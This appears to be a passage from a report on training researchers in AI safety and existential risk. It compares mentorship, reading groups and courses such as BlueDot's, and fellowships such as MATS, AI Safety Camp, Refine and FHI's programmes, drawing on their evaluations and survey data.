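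Ma and colleagues' data seem to support the dissenters. Students did best when they studied topics unlike their mentor's and wrote few of their papers with him. A student who wrote every paper with her mentor had less than a quarter of the odds of winning a prize that she would have had writing none with him. *What does a great mentor actually give you?* (2026) concludes that the usual advice is right to tell students to find a great mentor, but nearly backwards in telling them to do what the mentor does.

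The result is weaker than it looks, because the team measured the share of papers written with the supervisor over a whole career. A student who writes four papers with her supervisor and then leaves research has a share of 100 per cent. If she stays and writes 96 more without him, the share falls to 4 per cent. Successful people may therefore have a low share of joint papers because success gave them time to write many others. Long careers also give people more opportunity to move away from their first topic.

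Liénard and colleagues looked only at papers from before training ended and found a different pattern. Trainees whose work was closer to their second mentor's were more likely to continue, and those who had published more with their first mentor later trained more people. The two studies measure different kinds of success, but their results are consistent if a student learns by working closely with a mentor and later applies what she learned to her own research problems.

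The German dismissals are the better test of Gorbunov's advice. If mentors usually did more harm than good, students who lost eminent professors should have done better, but they did worse. That is an average, so a few students could still have benefited because their professors would have discouraged their best ideas. The evidence also comes from mathematics, where a student can sometimes settle a disagreement by producing a proof. A student who believes her mentor has misjudged a question about the collapse of civilisation can't settle it that way, so the mentor's mistake can go uncorrected for years.

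She can protect herself by asking a second mentor. Suppose each mentor wrongly rejects a third of good ideas and correctly rejects four-fifths of bad ones, and that their errors are independent. If she drops an idea whenever her only mentor rejects it, she loses a third of her good ideas. If she drops it only when both reject it, she loses a ninth, but she keeps 36 per cent of her bad ideas instead of 20 per cent. That trade-off may make sense if she can test ideas quickly, but not if each takes a year. The second opinion is most useful when it comes from a different research group.

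### Many willing mentors, few supervisors

Advising people to find a second mentor is useful only if there are enough mentors, and the evidence from AI safety seems contradictory. MATS expected to take about 80 scholars (its term for participants) in its winter 2024–25 programme, but 87 people applied to mentor them and asked for 223 scholars in total. For the following summer, 115 people applied to be mentors. Yet the employers MATS interviewed at the end of 2025 said that a shortage of senior people who could supervise juniors was a major limit on their growth.

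This is partly because applying to mentor doesn't show that someone would do it well. MATS asked 12 advisers from research organisations, AI companies, policy institutes and funders to rate the applicants from 1 to 10, and a typical applicant received four ratings. It chose 38 mentors, generally accepting those who averaged 7 or more and taking some between 5 and 7 to keep a variety of research areas. But it set the cut-offs partly to fit the number of places, so many of those it turned away may have been capable mentors.

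The ratings may also be less exact than the cut-offs imply. When Baig and colleagues asked experienced researchers to rate proposals separately, they barely agreed on which ones they preferred. Rating a person with a known record is probably easier, and averaging four opinions helps, but the difference between a 6.8 and a 7.2 may mean very little. One reader complained that outsiders could not check the process without knowing who the advisers were. MATS had kept the names private so that advisers would be candid, and it later published ten of the twelve.

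The surplus varied by field. MATS accepted 7 of 24 applicants in interpretability and 11 of 18 in oversight and control, which concerns how people can supervise AI systems and limit the harm they do. In governance, 6 of 15 applicants became mentors, and they took only 8 scholars between them. The most sought-after mentors had less time than the total suggests. Some took fewer scholars than MATS offered them, and even after turning to its waiting list, MATS filled only 77 places.

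A fellowship can have more mentors than it needs while its graduates compete for very few supervised jobs, mainly because mentoring someone for a few months requires much less than employing them. Suppose a senior researcher can guide three fellows at a time for three months, twice a year, for a total of six people a year. If she instead runs a team of four who each stay for three years, she has room for four new people every three years, or about 1.3 a year. She can therefore introduce between four and five times as many people to the field by mentoring them as by employing them.

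Employers respond by hiring people who need little supervision, so juniors have fewer chances to become senior. MATS found another obstacle at some larger organisations, which had enough capacity to grow but could not get approval for more staff.

Programmes can stretch the supply of mentors by giving each one more people. The typical scholar in the summer 2024 programme shared a mentor with one other scholar, and by the following winter with two. This probably has a drawback, since Ma and colleagues found that students did less well when their mentor had more of them. However, mentors with many students may also differ from others in other ways.

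Another way is to hire research managers, who help researchers plan a project, notice when they are stuck, and make sure they arrive at meetings with the mentor knowing what to ask. They are what MATS calls Amplifiers. Suppose a mentor has six hours a week and each fellow takes two of them, one for judging ideas and one for planning and chasing deadlines. If a manager takes over the planning and deadlines, the mentor can guide six fellows instead of three. The manager can't also take over judging ideas unless she knows the field about as well as the mentor does, which limits how many fellows each mentor can guide.

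Research managers also see how a mentor behaves. An adviser who admires a researcher's papers may not know whether he often cancels meetings or rewrites his students' plans for them. MATS uses ratings from research managers and former scholars, along with advisers' views, to decide how many scholars a returning mentor should have.

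## What do reading groups and introductory courses contribute?

Reading groups and introductory courses let people start learning about existential risk before anyone agrees to mentor them. They need much less of senior researchers' time than mentoring does, because members learn mostly from set readings and from one another. BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses on AI safety, pays facilitators to lead five to ten courses each, as it explains in *2022 AI Alignment course impact*. If each course had eight people, one facilitator would reach 40 to 80 newcomers, whereas a mentor might guide three.

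### How a group works

BlueDot's first course began as AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* describes the course's original design. Organisers put participants into groups of four to six with similar knowledge of machine learning and AI safety. Each week, members did the core readings and one of two exercises, then discussed them with a facilitator for an hour and a half. The first half of the course covered reasons to worry about AGI, and the second half covered proposed technical solutions. Participants then spent several weeks on their own projects, which they presented at a final session.

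The current version, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, takes 30 hours over six weeks or six days. For each unit, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join about eight others for a two-hour video call. BlueDot has moved the project into a separate 25-hour programme. Some student groups ask for less time; the plan for one eight-week group, *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, requires no preparation outside the weekly two-hour session.

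*Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby, 2020) describes Stanford's course for first-year students. In spring 2020, students had two lectures and two discussion sections a week on pandemics, nuclear war, environmental destruction and AI. They also studied why people find extinction hard to think about and forecast. For the first class on nuclear war, they read a timeline of near-accidents, a paper on nuclear winter and a short story by Ray Bradbury, and watched videos on trust and arms control.

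Written work counted for 60 per cent of the grade, all of it for a single project. Students handed in an annotated bibliography in the third week, then an essay, an outline with a memo on what they would revise, and finally a paper. They met their section leader twice and reviewed one another's work in small groups. Each student therefore got several rounds of feedback on one piece of writing, which few newcomers get outside a university.

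### What participants gain

Participants seem to gain background knowledge most reliably. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reviewed one round of BlueDot's course using interviews, exercises, projects and facilitators' impressions. Most of the participants interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques. Participants also gain a shared vocabulary, so a student who already knows what interpretability is can spend her first meeting with a mentor on a research idea.

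A group also provides peers. Participants told BlueDot that the discussions helped them understand the material, meet people and keep up with the reading. Some of these contacts last. The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* reports that the Stanford course led to a new degree track and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which involved around 20 undergraduates. The initiative planned to fund 10 to 20 student projects, according to the paper's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020).

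The effect on motivation is harder to judge. One student told Stanford News (2020) that the course was among the most impactful of his first year, but he was stuck on a nearly empty campus during a pandemic, which had made the danger easier to imagine. Jones rated BlueDot's course only "okay" on motivation. Some participants didn't grasp how much harm a catastrophe could do, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety the organisers wanted them to care about.

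Finally, a course gives someone a quick but limited test of whether the work suits her. BlueDot's course and project together take 55 hours, compared with about 500 for a three-month full-time fellowship. Someone who enjoys the course has learned only that she likes reading and discussing the subject. Dropping out is weak evidence that the work doesn't suit her, because people often drop out for lack of time. In an earlier round, PhD students were the most likely to produce a high-quality project, at 27 per cent. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* suggests this is because they already do similar work and have flexible schedules.

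### What happened to the 2022 participants?

BlueDot offered 342 people places on the 2022 course, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. It judged that 18 of them were already working on AI safety. About two years later, it searched for all of them online, sent a survey, and concluded that 123 were working on AI safety more or less full-time.

Most of the 105 new entrants had planned to enter the field before the course began. BlueDot identified 20 who had expressed no interest in a career in AI safety, and believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. If the course brought in all 20, it cost about £7,500 for each of them, or about £15,000 if the true number is 10. BlueDot believes the course also helped the other 85 find work sooner or do it better, but that is harder to check.

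There was no comparison group. Interest in AI grew a great deal between 2022 and 2024, and some people with no plans to work on AI safety would have formed such plans anyway. Applicants whom BlueDot narrowly rejected would make a useful comparison group. BlueDot also had no reliable record of who attended in 2022 or who did the reading, so it couldn't check whether people who participated more fully were more likely to enter the field.

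BlueDot now advertises that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". *Do AI safety talent programmes work* criticises BlueDot for publishing this figure without defining an impactful role or explaining how it was calculated. The older evaluation is more useful because readers can see what BlueDot counted and disagree with its judgement about the 20.

### What people in the field credit

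Another approach is to ask people already in the field what led them there. In late 2020, Eli Rose and Claire Zabel did this for Open Philanthropy, a large funder. They surveyed people doing or considering work to improve the long-run future, many of them on risks from AI and biology. Of 242 people invited, 217 (90 per cent) replied, a high rate for a survey that took about three hours, though respondents received $200.

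In answer to one question, respondents named the few things that had helped them most. Organisations got roughly 40 per cent of the credit, specific people 30, books and other content 15, and groups and discussion platforms 10. Yet Rose and Zabel found that respondents listed local effective altruism groups among their top influences more often than any of the other 33 items tracked. These results are compatible because the 40 per cent was divided among many organisations.

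University groups received 64 per cent of the credit that respondents gave to groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44 per cent. These four were older than many others and recruited from students who would probably have had successful careers anyway, though they may also have been especially well run. A fair number of respondents were already interested enough to have founded or organised the groups they credited.

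The high response rate limits nonresponse bias but doesn't make the sample representative. Rose and Zabel invited people whose careers they or their advisers considered especially promising, and they acknowledge that the results are mainly about success stories. Suppose one group brings ten people into the field and puts off twenty who would otherwise have joined, while another brings in five and puts off nobody. In a survey of people in the field, the first group would get twice as much credit, although the second did more good.

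Respondents also can't know what they would have done without a group. Someone who found the field through a reading group in 2016 may credit the group, but might otherwise have found the field through a podcast in 2017. And because the survey was about what had increased respondents' positive impact, they could credit a group for introducing them to a future employer even if it hadn't made them better at research.

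### Does discussion help people learn?

Experiments in university teaching give better evidence about learning, though they don't cover existential risk. Scott Freeman and colleagues (2014) combined 225 studies that compared lectures with active learning in science, engineering and mathematics courses. In active learning, students spend some of the class solving problems or discussing questions. Students in the active classes scored about half a standard deviation higher on tests, and 22 per cent of them failed the course, compared with 34 per cent in lectures.

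Students in a discussion may copy whoever sounds most confident. Michelle Smith and colleagues (2009) checked for this in a genetics course. Students answered a question alone, discussed it with their neighbours and answered it again. Before they were told the correct answer, they answered a new question on the same idea, again alone. On average, 52 per cent were right at first, 68 per cent after discussion and 73 per cent on the new question. If they had only been copying, they should have done worse on the new question. The extra time to think may explain part of the gain.

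These studies compare discussion with lectures, but many people who join a reading group would otherwise have read the same papers on their own. The studies also used questions with known answers. The results therefore give good reason to expect discussion to help someone understand how soot blocks sunlight, but weaker reason to expect it to help her decide whether nuclear winter is worth two years of her research.

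Participants' own ratings are a poor guide to how much they learned. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned Harvard physics students to a lecture or an active class on the same material. The students in the active class learned more but felt that they had learned less, probably because the effort made them notice their confusion. BlueDot Impact's *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that 91 per cent of the course's core resources had an average rating above 4 out of 5. This shows that participants liked the readings, but not how much they learned from them. An organiser who dropped the material participants found difficult could easily make a course more popular but less useful.

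### The IDEA protocol

Groups can also practise making judgements, but if a facilitator begins by asking what everyone thinks, the first confident answer can sway the rest. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which Mark Burgman and others developed to get better estimates from groups of experts, is designed to prevent this.

Suppose five members of a reading group want to estimate the chance that the World Health Organization will declare a new international health emergency within a year.

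1. **Investigate.** Each person researches the question alone and privately writes down the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and a best guess. The best guesses are 10, 15, 20, 25 and 60 per cent, with a mean of 26.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names. Members compare evidence and look for reasons why the estimates might be wrong, but don't try to agree. It turns out that the person who wrote 60 had counted extensions of existing emergencies.
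3. **Estimate.** Each person privately writes a second set of numbers. The best guesses are now 12, 20, 20, 25 and 28 per cent.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines them, usually by taking the mean, which is 21 per cent.

The private first round matters because averaging works best when people make different mistakes. If each of *n* people has a typical error of size *s*, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, the typical error of their average is *s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*). For five people with unrelated errors, the average has a typical error of 0.45*s*. If they influence one another until the correlation reaches 0.6, that error rises to 0.82*s*, and most of the benefit of averaging is lost.

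Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol by randomly assigning 76 people to eight groups and asking them to predict 14 quantities related to the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than individuals', and discussion improved both, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording.

Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues used a similar process for a task closer to research. Beginners and more experienced people judged whether findings from early COVID-19 papers would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The team then repeated 29 of the studies. After discussion, the beginners classified 69 per cent correctly and the experienced participants 61 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Newcomers can therefore do useful work of this kind, but neither group was very reliable.

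A reading group could use the protocol every week with almost no extra work. Members would get feedback on questions that resolve during the course, but for most questions about existential risk they would learn only where they disagree and why.

### From reading to research

A person can read fifty papers on nuclear winter and discuss them intelligently without choosing a research question or producing a result. Course organisers have usually made the hardest choices for her by deciding which questions matter and which papers to read. Organisers have tried to address this by asking participants to write critiques, repeat published studies or do their own projects.

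Critiques are the easiest of these to add. For their final project, participants in the *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* can critique a claim they disagree with. *Notes on EA-related research, writing, testing fit, learning, and the Forum*, a guide for people considering research careers, suggests taking an influential paper and trying to find every error in it. This trains members to be suspicious, especially if they search separately and then compare lists.

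Someone who repeats a study gets clearer feedback, because she can compare her results with the published ones. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists projects that include a reproduction of a study that tested whether language models will try to persuade people on harmful topics, and an audit of a test for sycophancy. The reproduction follows someone else's plan, so it isn't original research in itself. But a failed reproduction often raises a question that nobody has answered, and auditing a test means asking whether it measures the right thing.

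A final project comes closest to original research because the participant chooses the question. In BlueDot's course, the share of participants who submitted a project rose from 17 per cent in early 2023 to 36 per cent in March 2024 and 50 per cent in June 2024. Jones thinks keeping groups together, setting weekly goals and providing templates may have helped. Judges rated 56 per cent of the June projects high-quality, up from 42 per cent in March, but BlueDot began recruiting its judges more formally in June, so they may have applied a different standard.

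Participants had about 20 hours for these projects, which some considered too little. They also found that their peers often knew too little about their topic to give useful feedback.

A class can occasionally produce an influential result. MIT's *Safeguarding the Future* (2025), the syllabus of a course on several global risks, sets aside days for projects and mentions one such result from 2023. Students with no scientific training spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help them plan a pandemic, and got worrying answers. Their teachers wrote up the exercise, and it drew wide attention to the risk. But the course had set the question, and the exercise didn't compare the chatbots with an ordinary search engine.

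These exercises suggest which subskills a group can train. Members can practise communication by explaining a paper to someone who hasn't read it, and suspicion by looking for the paper's faults. They can also practise turning a vague question into a manageable one. However, Jones saw only a slight improvement in participants' writing, and thought more deliberate practice would help with critical thinking.

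Research taste is harder to teach this way. Jones thought that a template for project proposals had helped "quite a lot", but that most participants had improved only from "poor" to "okay". A group of beginners can spot a hopeless proposal but has little basis for choosing between two reasonable ones. Participants also run too few experiments to develop intuition, and they get no experience of working in government. Because a participant spends only 20 or 25 hours on a project, she doesn't find out whether she can keep working on a question after several months without a result.

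## How do fellowships train researchers?

A fellowship often lasts long enough for a newcomer to find out whether she can keep working on a question when results come slowly.

The first programmes of this kind were informal. In the summer of 2009 the Singularity Institute, a small Californian non-profit worried about advanced AI, invited about fifteen members of the online forum LessWrong to live and work together in a house in Santa Clara. It continued to host visiting fellows after that. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and from 2015 it held short summer programmes with CFAR for people who might join its mathematical research on AI.

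Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005, began training researchers because it had trouble hiring them. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that many people applied for its jobs, but they often seemed too focused on narrow topics and uninterested in connecting their research with other people's. The institute launched the Research Scholars Programme in 2018 to train the kind of researchers it wanted. Two years later, it took over a summer fellowship from the non-profit Centre for Effective Altruism.

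Programmes at other universities followed. MATS grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and ran its pilot in the winter of 2021–22. Students in Cambridge set up a summer fellowship covering AI, biological, nuclear and climate risks, which became the ERA fellowship and later concentrated on AI. AI companies now run programmes too, such as Anthropic's four-month fellowship. The early programmes mainly offered time and the chance to work around other people, whereas most of the newer ones offer a mentor and a defined project.

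### Two years to choose a question

Applicants to the Research Scholars Programme had to show that they could think of questions. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme*, they listed concrete questions they were curious about, ideally ones with definite answers that they could imagine finding within months or years. They also described two possible projects in about 350 words each, including what worried them most about each idea, though they did not have to pursue either if accepted. The institute gave promising applicants a trial task and interviewed the best of them. In a discussion under *What FHI’s Research Scholars Programme is like*, a reader relayed two reasons otherwise qualified applicants had been rejected. Some had explained a project's value too narrowly, without considering the long term, and others had ignored what might go wrong.

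The Future of Humanity Institute planned to offer about six posts and started with nine scholars. They received a salary for two years and kept most of their time for their own projects. Four times a year, a scholar could pick a question and work on it for six weeks under a supervisor. In the second year she chose a major project of three to six months that was meant to produce something useful. She met a personal adviser every fortnight and reviewed her progress every quarter with a board of advisers she had selected. Scholars also presented unfinished work to one another.

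The programme required some research but left scholars plenty of time for other work. Some helped write papers on moral uncertainty and on whether lone "biohackers", disgruntled scientists or governments pose the greatest biological danger. Others advised the Czech and British governments on COVID-19 or ran summer schools. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the programme's director, told Times Higher Education (*Oxford career oasis gives scholars time to escape tunnel vision*, 2021) that academic careers can involve a lot of pressure. The programme relieved scholars of some of that pressure while they worked out which questions were worth asking.

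About 11 of the first 19 scholars described their experience to the programme's manager, who warned that this group probably wasn't representative. Several liked the freedom best, and one called joining the best career decision they could have made at the time. But several also struggled with the freedom. One scholar with a master's degree in mathematics had expected to cope because they had already done research with very little supervision. But in mathematics they had years of experience and a community of peers, could tell whether a proof was valid, and had a supervisor who had suggested which theorem to aim for. At Oxford they could use any method from any discipline, and often couldn't tell whether a paper was good or whether it was time to change approach.

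The institute advised people who wanted detailed management not to apply. The mathematician's experience suggests that applicants may not know whether they need it, because someone who works independently in a field with clear standards can still struggle in one without them.

Other scholars wanted more senior people in their own subject. One, a philosopher, felt academically isolated, and another found that talks and seminars took up too much of the first year. The programme ended too early to show how much structure works best. From 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds, and the institute closed in April 2024. Sandberg, who worked there, blames the faculty's bureaucracy.

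### Part-time teams

AI Safety Camp suits people who can't leave a job or a degree. Each round now runs online for three months, and the organisers choose projects before recruiting most participants.

For the 2026 round, AI Safety Camp asked people with some research experience, such as a year of a doctorate or an earlier training programme, to propose projects. The idea didn't have to be original, but applicants had to understand it and know why they wanted to work on it. The organiser whose interests were closest to the proposal helped to improve it, and everyone who applied on time had at least one call with the team. Applicants had three weeks after the first deadline to finish revising, and the organisers judged only the revised version.

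Newcomers then applied to join particular projects, and each project lead chose a team. AI Safety Camp says one member, who may also be the lead, coordinates the team by scheduling meetings and checking on people's progress. Leads must spend at least 10 hours a week on the project, or about 130 hours over three months, which is a quarter of what a full-time fellow would work. Not every project is research. One that AI Safety Camp listed for 2026 was a YouTube channel for short videos.

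Project leads and team members practise different skills. A lead has to choose a question, narrow it, defend it to an organiser and explain it to people who might spend three months on it. A team member chooses from a list of projects (29 in the ninth round) and mostly learns to carry out a plan. The organisers have little involvement once a project starts, so the most experienced person on a team may be a second-year doctoral student. If she has chosen a poor question, there may be nobody on the team who can tell her.

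The advantage is that the camp can grow without competing for senior mentors. *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports that two staff ran the ninth round for 159 participants. In a fundraising appeal, AI Safety Camp put the cost of a normal round at $313,000, including small stipends, or just under $2,000 for each of the 160 people it expected. A minimal version, without stipends or any continuing help for the teams, would cost $58,000. When the 2026 round opened to project leads, the camp had no money for stipends.

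### Refine and the search for new approaches

Refine was a three-month fellowship that Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran in 2022 to produce researchers who would choose questions nobody else was asking. It had five participants and focused on conceptual research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* argued that newcomers who start alone can get hardly any feedback, because feedback comes mainly from other researchers and newcomers usually don't know any. Refine's participants spent their first week reading and doing exercises on how science makes progress, including how a mistaken idea can be productive. They then began writing up their ideas for the public and published about 25 posts in all. They did not have individual mentors, but Adam Shimi, who ran the programme, discussed his own ideas about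 research with them and commented on theirs.

In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi judged the programme by whether participants developed "radically different agendas", and gave it 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these did not differ much from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment.

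Two of the three reasons Shimi gave for the failure concerned how he chose participants. He had advertised on effective altruism and rationality sites, so the applicants resembled one another and were unlikely to include a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who wanted to start at once, could bear the strain of working independently, had their own ideas and could learn from mistakes. Each participant needed to improve on at least one of these.

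His third reason concerns training. He now thinks the programme should have started with a brief overview of existing research, exercises in tracing how a piece of work would lead to safe AI, and practice in finding flaws in models of the problem. The participants came to understand the problem well, but too late, and until then Shimi had to spend much of his effort working out how their ideas related to it. Even a programme that wants unorthodox ideas may therefore need to begin by teaching participants the standard ones.

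The score of 0 out of 5 is weak evidence against the design, because few people ever develop a radically new approach. If each participant had a 10 per cent chance of developing one, the chance that all five would fail is 59 per cent (0.9 to the power of 5). Even with a 30 per cent chance each, it is 17 per cent. All five participants said that Refine had been more useful than whatever they would otherwise have done, although they had no way to check.

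Shimi also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new approaches, because it leaves the hardest question, what someone must do to solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought this might make sense if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own. But he had a plan for studying the question himself, and MATS and other programmes were already training newcomers, so he decided not to run a second round. AFFINE has since tried something similar with an intensive retreat, where participants tutor one another and look for new ways to frame the problem.

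### Twelve weeks with a mentor

At MATS, a fellow's choice of mentor largely determines what they will work on. People apply to particular mentors, who set their own selection questions and tasks and decide whom to accept. In the winter of 2023–24, some applicants also took a programming test. One mentor gave his candidates a month of remote training and a short research project before making his final choice, so those he rejected also learned from the process.

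In summer 2026, MATS offered fellows 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or online, with a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager. In the 2023–24 programme, participants wrote a research plan, which former participants graded, and at the end presented their results to other participants and professional researchers. About three-quarters of fellows now continue for another 6 to 12 months with funding. The longest extension brings a fellow's total time to about 15 months, which is closer to the length of the Research Scholars Programme.

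How much a fellow chooses depends on the mentor. Some give fellows a project they have already planned. Others tell fellows to worry less about finishing a paper and to change direction often, because this helps them develop research taste.

Participants in the 2023–24 programme rated themselves on a 10-point scale and reported average gains of 1.9 points in breadth of knowledge, 1.5 in technical depth, 1.4 in research taste and 1.3 in working out how research would reduce the risk. There was no comparison group, and people may judge their own taste less accurately than their knowledge. But the order is plausible, because fellows on a project of a few months have many chances to learn facts but only a few to find out whether their research choices were good.

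### A summer fellowship that included biological risk

AI Safety Camp, Refine and MATS all deal with AI, but the Future of Humanity Institute's 2020 summer fellowship had a wider scope. Of its 27 fellows, 13 worked on AI governance, 4 on biological risk, 3 on technical AI safety and the rest on policy or broader questions about the long-term future.

The *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020* describes a six-week programme held remotely during the pandemic. Applicants submitted a research proposal, but the organisers used it only to assess them, and those accepted could work on something else. All but three fellows had a mentor, and most met theirs once a week for 30 to 60 minutes. Fellows also met another fellow each week and reported their progress to a small group. In the second week they introduced their projects in five-minute talks, in the fifth they could review their work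 with a template, and in the sixth most presented it.

Jonas Sandbrink, a doctor in training, and Joshua Monrad, a health policy student, both studied economic incentives for developing new vaccines. They and a collaborator wrote and later published a paper on vaccines that manufacturers could adapt to new pandemics. Another fellow, a junior doctor, looked at how genetic sequencing could help health authorities detect outbreaks.

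Fellows rated each part of the programme from −1 (harmful) to 2 (very valuable). Mentoring scored 1.73 and introductions to the institute's researchers 1.67, compared with 0.76 for the five-minute talks and 0.06 for a shared online office. The organisers estimated that mentoring took only about 170 hours in total, or seven hours per fellow.

Fifteen fellows reported some difficulty with their mental health. The pandemic may explain much of this, since it was the summer of 2020. But four said the fellowship had contributed, and two of them blamed its open-ended work and the lack of a clear path to success, the same difficulties the Oxford mathematician described.

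| Programme | Who picks the question | Length | Supervision | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research Scholars Programme | The scholar | 2 years | Adviser every fortnight; supervisor for optional projects | A substantial project in the second year |
| AI Safety Camp | The project lead; others choose from a list | 3 months, part-time | Organisers help with the plan, then the lead guides the team | Whatever the project sets out to produce |
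| Refine | The participant | 3 months | Comments from the organiser and other researchers | A new approach to alignment |
| MATS | Mentor and fellow, in the mentor's area | 12 weeks, often with 6 to 12 more months | Mentor and research manager | A research plan and a presentation, often a paper |
| 2020 summer fellowship | Usually the fellow | 6 weeks | Mentor about once a week | A project and an optional talk |

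### Freedom or an assigned project?

Suppose two newcomers each have 12 weeks to study whether testing sewage at airports would reveal a new virus early. Ravi's mentor gives him a dataset and asks how many infected passengers must land before a test is likely to detect the virus. In the second week, the mentor points out that many passengers never use the airport's toilets, and Ravi corrects his model. He finishes with a careful paper.

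Mei has to find her own question. Her first has already been answered, and her second needs data that no airport will share. She settles on a third with seven weeks left, which is only enough time for a rough analysis. She gets less practice than Ravi at building and checking a model, but she has chosen three questions and learned why two of them were bad.

Anyone who compared only their papers would conclude that Ravi had the better training. A reader of one of MATS's reviews similarly said that a participant might produce excellent work because the mentor handed over a ready-made project, without learning to form new ideas or choose between directions. Ravi got quick feedback because his mentor had already made the hardest choice, which was what question to study. He could still learn from that choice if he was told which questions the mentor had rejected and why.

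Freedom also gives people less practice in choosing questions than it seems to. A research scholar who joined every project cycle for two years would have chosen eight questions, which is more than most researchers choose in that time but still few to learn from. A scholar who spent a year on one question of her own would have had much more freedom than Ravi but hardly any more practice in choosing. AI Safety Camp's applicants get feedback on a choice of question within weeks, before anyone has spent months on it. The feedback is only an opinion, though, and doesn't show how the project would have turned out.

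Mentors have their own reasons to prefer assigned projects. In the 2023–24 MATS programme, 95 per cent of mentors said taking on another participant would have slowed their own work. An assigned project can make up for some of that time. In the 2020 summer fellowship, one fellow took on a project that the mentor would otherwise have wanted to do, and each hour the fellow worked saved the mentor a little less than an hour. A fellow who investigates her own question may learn more about choosing research questions, but the mentor gets less help. Programmes that depend on busy researchers may therefore come to favour assigned work even if it isn't the best training.

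LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London, puts participants in teams of three or four to write a technical paper with a supervisor. Participants in GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* spend three months on a project of their choice. The difference in subject may partly explain this. A technical team needs computing power, code and a supervisor who knows both, while a governance researcher can often start with documents and interviews.

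None of these programmes has randomly assigned some newcomers to choose their own questions and others to accept a mentor's, so nobody knows which approach produces better researchers. The mathematician's experience supports starting with an assigned project, because it gives a newcomer some idea of what good work in the field looks like before she has to judge her own. MATS can work this way if fellows make more of the choices themselves during the extension. But someone who spends her first year on other people's questions may get used to having them supplied.

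### What organisers changed

AI Safety Camp used to give participants much more say in the research question. At the first camp, in Gran Canaria in April 2018, participants proposed topics and formed teams around the most popular ones. They prepared online for about six weeks and worked together for ten days. Linda Linsefors and the other organisers found this hard to manage. They had accepted people on condition that they found a team, so participants were unsure whether they could come. A team of five split in two because one of its topics was too small for everyone. The organisers couldn't look for suitable advisers until they knew the topics, and senior researchers were slow to answer, so by then it might be too late.

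AI Safety Camp describes a later online round in which teams still decided on a research proposal together. The organisers switched to using project leads because assessing applications for the teams took more of their time than anything else, and reviewers often couldn't tell who would suit a project. Leads usually knew whom they wanted to work with. Settling the topic before recruiting the team solved these problems, but it also meant that most participants no longer practised choosing a question.

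Fellows can easily neglect broad study when a mentor is waiting for results on a narrow project. In summer 2023, MATS offered participants a general course on alignment, with four discussion sessions during their training, but about a quarter attended none and only 15 per cent attended all four. Many mentors had set their own reading, and some had told participants to give the course a low priority. MATS replaced the course with discussions of AI safety strategy for the next programme, and then planned to change the format of those too.

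It also changed the help that participants get besides mentoring. Its support staff originally kept what participants told them separate from any evaluation, so that participants could admit to problems without harming their prospects. In the following programme, research managers took over this role. The typical participant and the typical mentor both said that research managers helped them get about 10 per cent more done. The typical mentor valued the help at $3,000 and the typical participant at $1,000, perhaps because a mentor's time is worth more.

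The same review led MATS to plan for more governance mentors and less interpretability research, which had been the topic of 52 per cent of the final presentations. Readers of its previous review had disagreed about whether participants favoured projects with quick, clear feedback over more speculative ones. MATS replied that projects which often test ideas against reality tend to be the most valuable, and that it supported speculative work partly in case the main approaches failed.

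MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after former participants said in a survey that they would have come for less. This let it accept about 18 more people in a programme of 63. The survey could not include anyone who had stayed away because of the money, and MATS heard of one person deterred by the lower rate. The 2026 stipend is about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week, so pay remains close to the reduced rate.

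Fellows in the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2018 summer programme said that six weeks was too short. The organisers extended it to eight weeks in 2019, but fellows still found it too short. The organisers doubted that another two weeks would have added much, and the Future of Humanity Institute went back to six weeks in 2020. Its organisers admitted that this was slightly too short for a research project, but they expected fellows to benefit mostly from contacts, knowledge and better career decisions.

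The 2020 fellows thought each week was about equally valuable, estimating that each provided between 14 and 17 per cent of the programme's total value. If so, a seventh week might have been worth about as much as the sixth. The organisers thought their successors should seriously consider a longer programme, but were not sure it would be worth the cost. They had explained in the first days that the programme could succeed in several different ways, but thought that telling fellows beforehand would have helped them plan. They also regretted not offering a way to give anonymous feedback. Without one, their review was probably too favourable.

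## Do fellowships make better researchers or pick them?

Most people who complete a well-known AI safety fellowship go on to work in AI safety. The fellowships may have trained them well, or may have chosen people who were already on their way into the field. A funder, or a newcomer deciding whether to apply, needs to know the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened to participants and what would have happened without the programme.

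### What alumni report

When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 72 of them replied, or 46 per cent. Of those who replied, 78 per cent were working on alignment and 68 per cent had published research. The share of all alumni working on alignment could have been anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents were, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. It was probably lower than 78 per cent, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

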